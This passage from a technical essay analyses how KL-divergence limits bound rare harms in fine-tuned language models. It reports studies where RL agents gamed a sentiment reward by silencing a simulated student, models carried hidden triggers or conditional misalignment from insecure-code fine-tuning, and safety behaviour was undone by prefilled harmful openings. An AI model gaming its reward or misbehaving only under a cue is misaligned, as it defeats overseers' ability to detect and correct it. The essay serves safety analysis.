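All these figures assume a limit on KL(π‖π0). If the limit applies to KL(π0‖π) instead, the guarantee for rare harms becomes much weaker. The same sorting argument gives kl(p‖q) ≤ K, with the two rates in the opposite order. For a very small p, this allows q to reach about

1 − e^(−K).

The bound no longer depends on p. A budget of 0.01 nats allows a harm rate of 1%, a budget of 1 nat allows 63%, and a budget of 5 nats allows 99.3%, whether the event was one in a million or one in a billion under the reference. Even an event that was impossible under the reference can become this likely. Harmful outputs have almost no weight in an average over the reference's outputs, so the divergence comes almost entirely from the harmless ones. Each of those loses a share q of its probability, which adds −ln(1 − q) nats however rare the harm was.

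For this order of the arguments, Seldin gives the closed-form bound q ≤ p + √(2pK) + 2K. When p is tiny, the bound is about 2K. At K = 0.01 that is 2%, twice the exact value but well below Pinsker's 7%.

The distinction is easy to miss because papers often use the phrase "the KL divergence from the reference" without giving the order of the arguments. Training a model to maximise the likelihood of the reference's outputs minimises KL(π0‖π). A small loss on such data is weak evidence about new harms, since the reference hardly ever produces examples of them.

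Limiting KL(π0‖π) protects behaviour that the reference shows often. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, prove that an event with a probability of at least one half under the reference keeps a probability of at least ¼e^(−2K). If the reference refuses a dangerous request at least half the time, the adapted model must still refuse it at least 3.4% of the time at K = 1. This guarantee is weak, but the same limit on KL(π‖π0) gives none, because a model can stop producing an output that had probability one half with a divergence of only 0.69 nats. Safety can depend on either limit, since one on KL(π‖π0) prevents outputs that the reference can't produce, while one on KL(π0‖π) preserves the possibility of outputs that it can, such as refusals.

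### One event, many strings

In the earlier example from Kwa and colleagues, producing one token sequence 1% of the time takes 13.35 nats, which seems to contradict the table. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 1% takes only 0.082 nats, and 13.35 nats would be enough to raise it to 97%.

Both cases use the same formula and differ only in p. The reference model gives the sequence a log-probability of −1,339.70, so p is about 10⁻⁵⁸². If the trained model produces the sequence 1% of the time, the log ratio is 1,339.70 − 4.61, and weighting it by 1% adds 13.35 to the KL divergence. When p is this small, even its logarithm is large, so a KL budget does limit how often a model can repeat one bizarre sequence.

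However, harm seldom depends on one exact wording, so the tiny probability of a single string doesn't measure how rare the harm is. Suppose a harmful answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of e^(−2), about 14%, given the text before it. Nothing about this answer is unusual, yet the exact string has a probability of e^(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷. If answers like it together have a probability of one in a million, there must be around 10⁸¹ of them.

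The three-part split of the divergence shows the effect of using a fixed wording. A model that raises the probability of A to 1% but keeps the reference's mix of wordings has a divergence of only 0.082 nats, the binary KL term. If the model always gives the harmful answer in the same words, the change inside A adds 1% of the log ratio between 1 and that string's share of A under the reference, or 1.86 nats. The total is then 1.94 nats, about 24 times the divergence for equally frequent harm in varied wording. A KL budget therefore limits repetition of a fixed harmful answer far more than it limits the harmful behaviour.

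So p must be the probability of the whole event, and a developer who counts too few wordings will underestimate p and get a bound that is too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a method for adding up the wordings. It explores the tree of possible continuations of a prompt, guided by a direction in the model's internal activity associated with harmful responses, and sums the probabilities of the harmful outputs it finds. The sum is a certain lower bound on p, because unexplored outputs can only add to it. But the KL bound requires an upper limit on p, which a list of known harmful strings can't provide, however long it is.

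## From tokens to long outputs

A KL budget covers a whole output, but training software usually reports divergence per token. The importance of a figure as small as 0.001 nats per token depends on how many tokens the model writes and how the divergence is spread among them.

### The chain rule

Because an output's probability is a product over its tokens, the log of its likelihood ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. Averaging this sum over the adapted model's outputs gives the chain rule:

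KL(π‖π0) = E[ Σ KL( π(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π0(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ],

where the sum runs over the positions t in the output, and E is the average over texts y that the adapted model writes. Each term is a per-token KL, the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions after the same preceding text.

Suppose an output has two tokens, and the adapted and reference models diverge by 0.1 nats on the first. For 90% of first tokens sampled from the adapted model, the two models agree completely on the second token. For the other 10%, they diverge by 2 nats. The divergence over the whole output is 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3 nats.

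The sum of per-token divergences depends on which model writes the text. *TeamTR* (2026), on training teams of language models, uses the chain rule in the opposite order. The policy from before the update writes the text, so the sum estimates the divergence of the old policy from the new one. If a developer computes KL(π‖π0) at each token of text written by the reference model, the result generally equals neither KL(π‖π0) nor KL(π0‖π) for whole outputs. This measurement gives too little weight to text that only the adapted model tends to write, which is where a new harm would appear.

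### What a small cap adds up to

If the per-token KL is at most ε after any preceding text, then the KL for an output of at most T tokens is at most Tε. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) apply this in reverse by dividing a budget for the whole output among its tokens.

The table uses a cap of ε = 0.001 nats and the exact bound on q from the binary KL.

| Length in tokens | Total divergence allowed (nats) | Largest q, p fixed at 1 in a million | Largest q, p growing with length |
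|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.5% | 11.8% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 76% | 100% |
| 13,816 | 13.82 | 100% | 100% |

If p is fixed, the bound reaches 100% at about 13,800 tokens, and the cap then excludes nothing. But p usually grows with length, because a longer output gives the reference more chances to produce something harmful. The last column assumes that the reference's harm rate is one in a million for every 100 tokens, so p is about one in 10,000 for an output of 10,000 tokens. The bound then reaches 100% at about 9,300 tokens. The growth in p matters less than the growth in the budget, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of p.

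A budget of 0.000014 nats keeps a one-in-a-million harm below ten times its reference rate. Spread over an output of 1,000 tokens, that budget allows an average of only 14 billionths of a nat per token.

Error bounds in reinforcement learning theory also loosen as outputs get longer. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how far a training update's predicted gain in reward can be from the true gain. For outputs of 4,096 tokens and a per-token KL of at most 0.0001, the classical bound on this error is 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. The paper's new bounds grow more slowly with length and give 8.2, or 4.1 with extra information about total variation, which is still above the maximum reward. These bounds use the KL from the policy that generated the training samples, with the arguments in the opposite order to KL(π‖π0).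 Capping KL(π‖π0) at 0.0001 per token would allow 0.41 nats in total and a harm rate of up to 4.2% for p = one in a million.

### Agents that act over many turns

An agent alternates between its own actions and replies from its environment, such as the output of a program or a message from a user. The chain rule applies to the probability of the whole record as it does to that of a single response. If the environment is the same for both models, each reply has the same probability under both, given the history so far, so its log ratio is zero. The divergence between the two models over the whole record is therefore the expected sum of the divergences between their actions. *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control* (Mukherjee, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how much stock a shop should order, proves this result.

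Therefore only the agent's own tokens count, but there can be many of them. An agent that writes 500 tokens a turn under a cap of 0.001 nats per token can use up the 13.8 nats during its 28th turn. Over 200 turns, the cap allows 100 nats.

The divergence also doesn't depend on what an action does. A short command that deletes a database adds no more divergence than a harmless command with the same probabilities under the agent and the reference, and its effects on the environment add none. Cohen and colleagues add that an agent can behave exactly like the reference for a hundred turns and save its whole divergence budget for the turn when a different action is useful.

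They define the divergence as the maximum over everything the agent might observe, so their budget holds whatever the environment does. A budget that holds only on average in one environment may fail in another. The environment itself must also stay the same when the adapted model replaces the reference model. If several copies of the adapted model exchange messages, each copy's environment includes the others, and their tokens add to the divergence of the joint record.

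### One decisive token or a gradual drift

The bounds in the table above assume only that the total divergence is limited. Capping the divergence at every token is a stronger condition, and how much it helps depends on how the harm arises. Three simple cases show this, each with a cap of 0.001 nats per token and a reference harm rate of about one in a million.

| How the harm comes about | q at 1,000 tokens | q at 10,000 tokens |
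|---|---|---|
| One choice at a fixed position | 0.023% | 0.023% |
| One choice that can come at any position | 9.1% | 55% |
| Many small choices that add up | 0.04% | 39% |
| Upper bound from the chain rule | 9.5% | 76% |

In the first case, a single token decides the outcome, such as a "yes" or "no" to a dangerous request. The cap lets the probability of "yes" rise from one in a million to about 226 in a million. That is a large increase, but the harm remains rare regardless of the output's length. Without the cap, the model could use a total budget of 10 nats on this one token and say "yes" 76% of the time.

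A per-token cap adds almost no protection beyond the chain rule's limit if the decisive token can come anywhere in the output. Suppose a harmful instruction could begin at any of 1,000 positions, with a probability of one in a billion at each. The cap lets the probability at each position rise to about 96 in a million. Over all 1,000 positions, this adds up to 9.1%, close to the chain rule's limit of 9.5%.

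In the third case, no single token is harmful. Each token is a choice between a neutral word and a slightly hostile one, equally likely under the reference, and an output of 10,000 tokens counts as harmful if at least 5,238 of them are hostile. The cap allows the probability of the hostile word to rise from 50% to 52.2%. Nobody would notice this change at any one token, but it makes 39% of outputs harmful. At 1,000 tokens, with the threshold lowered to keep p at about one in a million, the same change makes only 0.04% of outputs harmful. Real text is less regular than a series of coin tosses, but a slow change of tone or a growing tendency to agree with a user could build up in a similar way.

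In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to uniform per-token limits for a related reason. A change to an early token affects all the text after it, so their analysis of training error gives a token's divergence more weight when more tokens follow it. Their method sets stricter limits near the start of a response. It also tracks a weighted average of the divergence so far and allows less at the next token when that average is high. On competition mathematics problems, the method made training more stable and gave better average scores than uniform limits at several model sizes.

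The running limit makes it harder for every token to sit at its own maximum, but because it applies to an average, the total can still grow in proportion to length. It measures total variation from the policy that generated the latest samples, and it leaves some tokens out of the training update. This influences what the model learns next but doesn't cap the resulting model's divergence. Ruling out gradual drift requires a fixed limit on the total, and restraining a single decisive token also requires a limit at each position.

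### What a per-token average hides

Many training systems control the average divergence per token rather than the total or the largest value. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a method for training agents, drops a sampled record from training when the average divergence of its tokens exceeds a threshold. An average has the same scale at every length, whereas a sum grows as outputs get longer, and a maximum can too. This makes the average a sensible choice for keeping training stable, but it removes the dependence on length that matters most for safety. An average of 0.001 nats per token gives a total of 0.1 nats for a 100-token reply and 10 nats for a 10,000-token one.

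Averaging can also hide a large change at a single token. Suppose a model matches its reference except at one position, where it raises the probability of harm from one in a million to 1%. The divergence is 0.082 nats, all of it at that token. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, it becomes 0.00008 nats, less than a tenth of the average for the drifting model above. Averaging hides the gradual drift for the opposite reason, since the average accurately describes every token and only the sum is alarming.

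Li and colleagues prove that a small total KL doesn't limit the largest per-token KL either. In their example, two models are 1 nat apart after one particular prefix and identical everywhere else. The total KL is 1 nat times the probability of that prefix, which can be arbitrarily small. The example works for KL in either direction, because both models reach the prefix with the same probability.

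When response lengths vary, multiplying the average per-token divergence by the mean length can give the wrong expected total. Suppose half of a model's responses have 100 tokens and no divergence, while the other half have 10,000 tokens and 0.002 nats per token. The average of the per-response averages is 0.001 nats, and the mean length is 5,050 tokens. Their product is 5.05 nats, but the true expected total is 10. Multiplying by the maximum length instead never underestimates the total, and in this example it gives exactly 10.

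There is good evidence that training can concentrate its changes on a few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a paper from a team at Alibaba, compares Qwen2.5-32B, one of the company's language models, with two versions further trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The researchers measured the differences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that can't exceed ln 2. On responses to problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the divergence was close to zero at over 98% of token positions for one version, SimpleRL, and at over 83% for the other, which was trained with a method called DAPO and no KL penalty.

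They then let the original model write the solutions but took the next token from a trained version wherever the two diverged strongly. With SimpleRL as the trained version, changing about 38 tokens per response, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, roughly matching SimpleRL itself. Matching the more capable DAPO version, at over 44%, took about 280 changed tokens. In the reverse experiment, putting about 29 of the original model's tokens into SimpleRL's responses brought its accuracy back down to 8%.

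The changed tokens mostly looked reasonable. Even where the models diverged strongly, the trained model's first choice was usually among the original model's top three, so a reader checking each word would find little to object to. An average over all positions would be a poor guide to what reinforcement learning changed in these models, although supervised fine-tuning spread its changes over many more tokens. These experiments concern mathematical ability, so they don't show that harmful behaviour is equally concentrated.

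### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The most direct test of a whole-output budget is the dialogue experiment by Cohen and colleagues. They used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI that was close to the state of the art at the time, to continue a transcript of a conversation between a teacher and a student. The unmodified model wrote the student's lines, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, a separate program scored how positive the reply's sentiment was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

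The reference was the same Mixtral base model. The agent started with 10 or 20 nats of divergence, and before each token its network set the fraction of the remainder to use. The program mixed the network's distribution with the reference's so that the divergence matched that amount where possible, then deducted the log probability ratio of the token drawn. The agent could therefore spread its divergence evenly or use most of it at once.

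Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it collected much less reward than the others, which left six.

The agents learned to increase their reward by keeping the student silent. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and it takes up very little of the transcript, so more replies fit. The 20-nat agents used a large part of their KL budget in the first few replies to establish this pattern. After several empty lines, the reference model assigns high probability to another, so continuing the pattern uses almost no more of the budget. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges, which again used the budget essentially only once. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small to change the spacing or force the student to stay silent, but they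 still used almost all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

The student's silence added nothing to the divergence, because the student was part of the environment. The divergence came from the agent's first few unusual lines, and the unmodified model produced what followed.

The researchers compared the teachers by asking GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to judge pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that each side won, with 95% confidence intervals in percentage points.

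| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% (±3.6) | 4.0% to 96.0% (±2.2) |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% (±4.1) | 29.0% to 71.0% (±5.1) |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% (±4.3) | 14.3% to 85.7% (±4.0) |

The judge preferred the base model to both kinds of agent by a wide margin, but it preferred the 10-nat agents to the 20-nat ones, so the tighter budget did limit the damage.

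The researchers then trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Even so, the share of the teacher's replies that were empty stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens has the same per-token average as 10 nats over 256, but it led to a far larger share of empty replies. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about total divergence instead of divergence per token.

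The experiment is consistent with the bound on rare events. If a model within 20 nats of its reference almost always shows a behaviour, the reference must have given that behaviour a probability of at least e^(−20), or about two in a billion. The experiment also shows that ordinary training found a low-KL route to such a behaviour and used the KL budget where it had the most lasting effect.

The experiment has considerable limits. The reward was a crude sentiment score, and the bad outcome was an unhelpful teacher, which Cohen and colleagues call bad but not catastrophic. They did not define a rare harmful event or measure its rate under the reference model beforehand. Each agent's policy had only one trainable layer, on top of a frozen model, so a fully trained network might use its KL budget differently. Dropping the weakest agent makes sense in a study of strong optimisation, but it makes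 the results less informative about a typical training run. There seems to be no published replication, so the result rests on six agents trained by one team.

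## Small averages and large shifts on rare prompts

The adapted model's KL divergence from the reference varies from prompt to prompt. A single reported figure is usually an average, and its meaning depends on which prompts were averaged.

KL(x) is the divergence between the two models' responses to one prompt x. Developers can report the average KL(x) over the prompts used in a training run. Users of the finished model send a different mix of prompts, and the average over that mix may be higher or lower. The worst-case divergence is the largest KL(x) over all prompts anyone could send.

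Training normally controls the average KL divergence over training prompts. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the standard RLHF objective as an average over prompts, so each prompt's divergence counts in proportion to how often the prompt appears in training.

Trust-region methods usually limit an average too. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), for example, writes the constraint as a limit on the expected divergence over sampled responses. *TROLL* (2025) is stricter because it caps the KL at each output token, but the cap is relative to the previous policy instead of a frozen reference.

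A limit on the average over prompts can be exceeded on individual prompts. A limit that holds for every prompt is stronger because it also holds for any average, as Li and colleagues point out for their own error bounds.

### One prompt in ten thousand

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response one time in a million, whatever the prompt. The adapted model behaves identically except on one prompt in 10,000, where its responses are always harmful and occur with the same relative frequencies as the reference model's harmful responses. On those prompts KL(x) is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, and on all others it is zero.

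The average divergence is therefore 13.8/10,000, or about 0.0014 nats per response. For 500-token responses, that is about 0.000003 nats per token, which a training log with four decimal places would display as 0.0000. Yet among a million responses a day, about 100 are now harmful instead of one, because every affected prompt gets a harmful response.

### What the average still guarantees

The bound on a single event does apply to the average, provided the event includes the prompt. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, treat the prompt and the response as one random draw and define failure as a set of prompt–response pairs. Both models receive prompts from the same source, so the prompts themselves add nothing to the divergence. The KL between the two joint distributions is then exactly the average of KL(x), and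 splitting the pairs into failures and non-failures gives

kl(q‖p) ≤ average KL,

where p and q are now harm rates over the whole mix of prompts.

With an average of 0.00138 nats and p at one in a million, q can be at most 0.029%, or about 295 harmful responses a day. The example, with about 100, is well within this limit. A model at the limit raises the harm rate equally on every prompt, from one to 295 in a million. This uses about 4.7 nats of the summed divergence per harmful response, compared with 13.8 when the adapted model always fails on a few prompts. For a given average KL, spreading the harm evenly can therefore cause more harm overall than concentrating it, at least when the reference is equally safe on every prompt.

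The same harm requires less divergence if the reference already fails mainly on these rare prompts. Suppose it causes harm in 1% of its responses to them and never elsewhere. Its overall harm rate is still one in a million, but making the harm certain now takes only ln(100), or 4.6 nats, on each affected prompt. The average over all prompts is 0.00046 nats, a third of the earlier figure, for the same 100 harmful responses a day. This case may be more realistic, because a model's failures are seldom spread evenly across prompts.

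The average divergence implies little about individual prompts. KL divergence can't be negative, so by Markov's inequality, the share of prompts with a divergence of t or more is at most the average divided by t. An average of 0.00138 nats therefore allows up to one prompt in 10,000 to have a divergence of 13.8 nats or more, exactly as in the example. It also allows one prompt in 724 to have a divergence of at least 1 nat.

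By the same reasoning, the average divergence within any group of prompts is at most the overall average divided by the group's share of prompts. We can then apply the event bound within the group. The table shows the results for an overall average of 0.00138 nats, again assuming that the event has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model on every prompt, and that all the divergence is in one group.

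| Share of prompts in the group | Average KL in the group (nats) | Largest harm rate in the group | Harmful responses from the group, per million responses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00138 | 0.029% | 295 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.0138 | 0.21% | 208 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.138 | 1.6% | 159 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.38 | 12.8% | 128 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.8 | 100% | 100 |

The total number of harmful responses varies by a factor of three, while the harm rate for the affected users varies by a factor of over 3,000. Keeping the harm rate below 1% in any group that makes up one prompt in 10,000 would require an average KL divergence across all prompts of at most 0.000008 nats per response. For a group that makes up one prompt in a million, the limit would be 100 times smaller.

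The divergence on a single prompt can be a good guide to harm on that prompt. Reichherzer and colleagues took six fine-tuned versions of one model and pushed each progressively further towards the same failure on the same prompt. The failure rates followed roughly the same curve when plotted against the divergence on that prompt, over about four orders of magnitude. This result may not extend to ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately pushed the models towards a known failure. Averaging the divergence over many prompts loses this information, because the average can be the same whether a few prompts change a lot or all of them change slightly.

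### When the mix of prompts changes

The example assumed that the affected prompts are equally common in training and deployment. Suppose they make up one prompt in 10,000 in training but one in 100 in deployment, perhaps because the service has attracted a new group of customers. The model is the same, but its average divergence over deployment prompts is now 0.138 nats, and about 10,000 of its million daily responses are harmful.

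If no prompt is more than c times as common in use as in training, the average divergence in use is at most c times the training average. For c = 100, this bound is 0.138 nats, which allows an overall harm rate of up to 1.6%, or about 15,900 harmful responses a day.

The calculation also needs the reference's harm rate on the new mix of prompts, which may differ from the rate measured in testing. In the version where the reference fails on 1% of the rare prompts, its overall harm rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000 when those prompts become 100 times as common. Using p from the old mix would then make the bound too low.

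An adversary can change the mix of prompts much more drastically. Someone who finds a prompt that reliably produces harm can send it thousands of times. For those conversations, the relevant quantity is the divergence on that one prompt rather than the average over other users' prompts. Only a limit on the worst-case divergence covers that prompt in advance.

No finite c exists for prompts that never occur in training. They have zero weight in the training average, so the average would be the same even if the two models behaved completely differently on them. A kind of prompt that belongs to the intended mix may also be missing from the actual data. If it makes up one prompt in 10,000, a random set of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none. A test set can miss it in the same way.

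Neural networks tend to treat similar prompts similarly, so a KL penalty on the training prompts probably restrains the model on many others. But a developer would have to check this empirically, and the tendency is least dependable for prompts unlike any in the training set.

Developers can improve coverage by choosing the prompts on which they compute the penalty. Bounding the average KL divergence separately for safety-related prompts gives a much stronger guarantee for those prompts than bounding an overall average in which they are one in 10,000. For a 2025 research programme, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to stop unwanted behaviour from spreading during fine-tuning when data on good behaviour is limited. A simple KL penalty on that data did better than more sophisticated methods and better than mixing the data into training. All the methods still involved a trade-off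 between capabilities and good behaviour.

### Change in the first few tokens

Measurements of real models show that large changes in behaviour can involve very few positions in a response. The best-known come from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* compared two open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, with the versions that the companies had trained to refuse harmful requests. They computed the per-token KL at each position of 330 harmful answers, which another model had given to harmful instructions. For both pairs, the KL was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

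Those first tokens are mostly the start of a refusal. Llama's safety-trained version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Even in the Llama model without safety training, supplying the opening words of a refusal cut the rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording.

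The safety-trained Llama model gave no harmful responses in the ordinary test, but when given the first ten tokens of a harmful answer to continue, it produced harmful output in 51.5% of cases. Training had changed how the model starts a response far more than how it continues one.

The safety-trained models did not write the answers used for this comparison, so the per-token figures don't add up to those models' KL divergence from the base models. Qi and colleagues measured something closer to the quantity that a KL anchor limits in another experiment. They fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama model on harmful examples, had the fine-tuned model write its own responses to harmful instructions, and measured its divergence from the safety-trained version. The divergence was again largest at the first tokens. Six training steps raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%.

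This rise requires a binary KL of at least 3.3 nats per response to a harmful instruction. That would be conspicuous in an average over harmful instructions alone. But if such instructions made up one prompt in 1,000, those 3.3 nats would add only 0.0033 nats to the overall average, or less than 0.00001 nats per token over 500 tokens.

A later paper, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), attributes this pattern to a base model's tendency to continue a refusal once it has begun one. Safety training therefore has little left to correct after the opening, and the paper's analysis finds that the learning signal is concentrated on the early tokens for this reason.

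*Sparse but Critical* reports a milder version of the pattern in models trained to solve mathematics problems. The average divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose slightly towards the end. Individual responses varied widely, with large changes scattered throughout.

Training can also put the changes elsewhere. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before it decides how to respond. The model's divergence from an otherwise similar model without the safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a safety method for reasoning models, the divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety-related prompts but is low on general ones. The average divergence therefore depends heavily on the share of safety-related prompts in the mix. The change is intended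 and beneficial here, but it shows that training can move a model a long way on one kind of prompt and leave it almost unchanged on others.

### Models that change only on some prompts

Harmful changes can be just as selective. One of Qi and colleagues' experiments used models with a hidden trigger, a piece of text that switches on harmful behaviour when it appears in a prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that harmful behaviour can also depend on the prompt when nobody has set out to create a trigger. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of good examples and insecure code. They then asked the models ordinary questions unrelated to programming, with and without an instruction to format the answer like code.

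| Model | Harmful or misaligned responses without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, hidden trigger | 7.6% | 90.9% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, hidden trigger | 2.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o, mostly insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, mostly insecure code | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The figures for the GPT models with the cue come from a mixture with 90% insecure code. A mixture with only 20% gave a rate nearly as high for GPT-4o, at 22.3%, and a rate of 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Further training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour produced models that could pass the standard questions and still misbehave with the cue. In another experiment, all the bad examples concerned fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to three general questions, but 1.4% to 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the same questions mentioned fishing, seafood or the maritime industry.

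Dubiński and colleagues measured behaviour rather than divergence, but the binary KL between the rates of such answers before and after training gives a lower bound on the divergence. If the original GPT-4o gave such answers once in a million times, the 25% rate implies a divergence of at least 2.9 nats on prompts with the cue. If one prompt in 10,000 had the cue, those prompts would add about 0.0003 nats to the average. The researchers sampled 100 answers per question, far too few to rule out changes of around one in a million on ordinary prompts.

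Ordinary reinforcement learning can also make a rare behaviour much more common on one prompt. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) compares OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, before and after training on tasks with checkable answers. One test prompt asked for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. The model refused in all of 50,000 samples before this training and complied in about one in 100 afterwards.

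The earlier model produced no failures in 50,000 samples, so its failure rate on this prompt was probably below six in 100,000. A rise from that rate to 1% requires a KL divergence of only 0.04 nats, which would be hard to notice even if the divergence were measured on this prompt alone. The harm in this example is trivial, though, and Goodfire discarded the least likely tokens when sampling, which may have hidden a small chance that the earlier model would comply.

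Some evidence also suggests that a strong constraint in the right place can prevent a selective change. When Qi and colleagues repeated their trigger experiment with a much stronger pull towards the original model on the first five tokens, the rate of harmful outputs on prompts with the trigger fell from 90.9% to 10.9% for Llama and from 82.3% to 1.9% for Gemma. But the training data contained the trigger, so the constraint acted directly on the affected prompts, and the result doesn't show what it would do for prompts outside the training data.

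Real models also differ from the one-in-10,000 example because their behaviour on other prompts seldom stays exactly the same. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that original and fine-tuned models give to possible next tokens on ordinary web text. The tokens that fine-tuning had boosted most often revealed its subject, even when the text was unrelated to it. Similarly, Goodfire found that a model trained to produce a phrase in response to a hidden trigger also produced it about once in 5,000 responses to random prompts without the trigger.

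Such traces can help an auditor find a selective change that does not show up in the average KL, but they are not always present. In models with deliberately added biases, Kocher and colleagues' method found signs of only about a third of the biases, and some behaviours that depended on the prompt's language appeared only when the researchers used text in many languages.

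## Whether training approaches the worst case

The bounds on q describe the most harmful model that a KL budget permits. Real training follows a reward or a set of examples chosen for reasons other than causing harm, so it may not approach this worst case. Whether it does depends on the reward, and the objective with a KL penalty is simple enough to work out which rewards lead there.

### The optimum of the penalised objective

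With a penalty of weight β, training tries to maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π0),

where r(y) is the reward for output y and E is the average over the adapted model's outputs. To find the maximum, define the distribution

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

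β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the reference with each output reweighted by exp(r/β). Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, call this result well known. According to Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, maximising reward under a hard limit on the divergence gives a policy of the same form, with a weight that makes the divergence equal the limit.

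Under this optimum, an output with reward r is exp(r/β)/Z times as likely as under the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the numerator is at most exp(R/β) and Z is at least 1, so no output, and therefore no event, can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely. The table shows this limit for R = 1.

| Penalty weight β | Largest possible increase | Limit on q, p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
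| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 in a million |
| 0.43 | 10 times | 10 in a million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁴³ times | none |

This guarantee is multiplicative, and at β = 0.1 it is far stronger than the one from KL alone. The divergence is then at most 1/β = 10 nats, which would allow a harm rate of 76%. But the multiplicative guarantee weakens quickly as β falls. Below about 0.07 it no longer excludes any harm rate for a one-in-a-million event, and most published values of β are well below that.

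Under the same formula, an output becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds β ln Z, which is never lower than the average reward of the reference model's outputs. If every harmful output scores below that average, harm becomes rarer at the optimum, and the developer's objection is correct.

Training makes harmful responses more likely when they score higher than harmless ones, and even a small difference in score can have a large effect. Suppose every harmless response scores 0.5, but the reward model mistakenly gives harmful ones 0.6. At β = 0.1, harmful responses become 2.7 times as likely. At β = 0.01, they become about 22,000 times as likely, which raises a one-in-a-million probability to about 2%. A reward model could easily make an error of 0.1 on a kind of response that was rare in its training data.

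In the extreme case, where the reward is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for the rest, the optimum is the worst-case model constructed earlier. A β of about 0.086 gives the version with a divergence of 1 nat and a harm rate of 9.5%. An attacker with access to fine-tuning might choose this reward, though no developer would.

### Stopping short of the optimum

The ratio bound applies only to π*, and real training seldom reaches it. Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that developers rarely train models to convergence and don't always use an explicit KL penalty. They still expect the policy to stay close to its starting point in KL. They may be right, but closeness in KL doesn't limit the ratio for a rare event.

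The rewritten objective implies that if a model's penalised score is δ below the best possible score, its divergence from the optimum, KL(π‖π*), is δ/β. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, a shortfall of 0.01 at β = 0.1 puts the model 0.1 nats from the optimum, so a harm with a probability of one in a million under π* could have a probability of 1.2% under the trained model. At β = 0.01, the same shortfall gives a divergence of 1 nat and allows a probability of 9.5%. Ruling out even a doubling of the harm's probability at β = 0.1 would require training to come within about 0.00000004 of the best score.

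These figures again describe what is mathematically possible. The likely effect of training depends on which outputs it samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) explains that standard reinforcement learning directly changes an output's probability only when the model produces that output during training. The probabilities of other outputs change indirectly, because all the probabilities must add up to 1 and because the network generalises from similar text.

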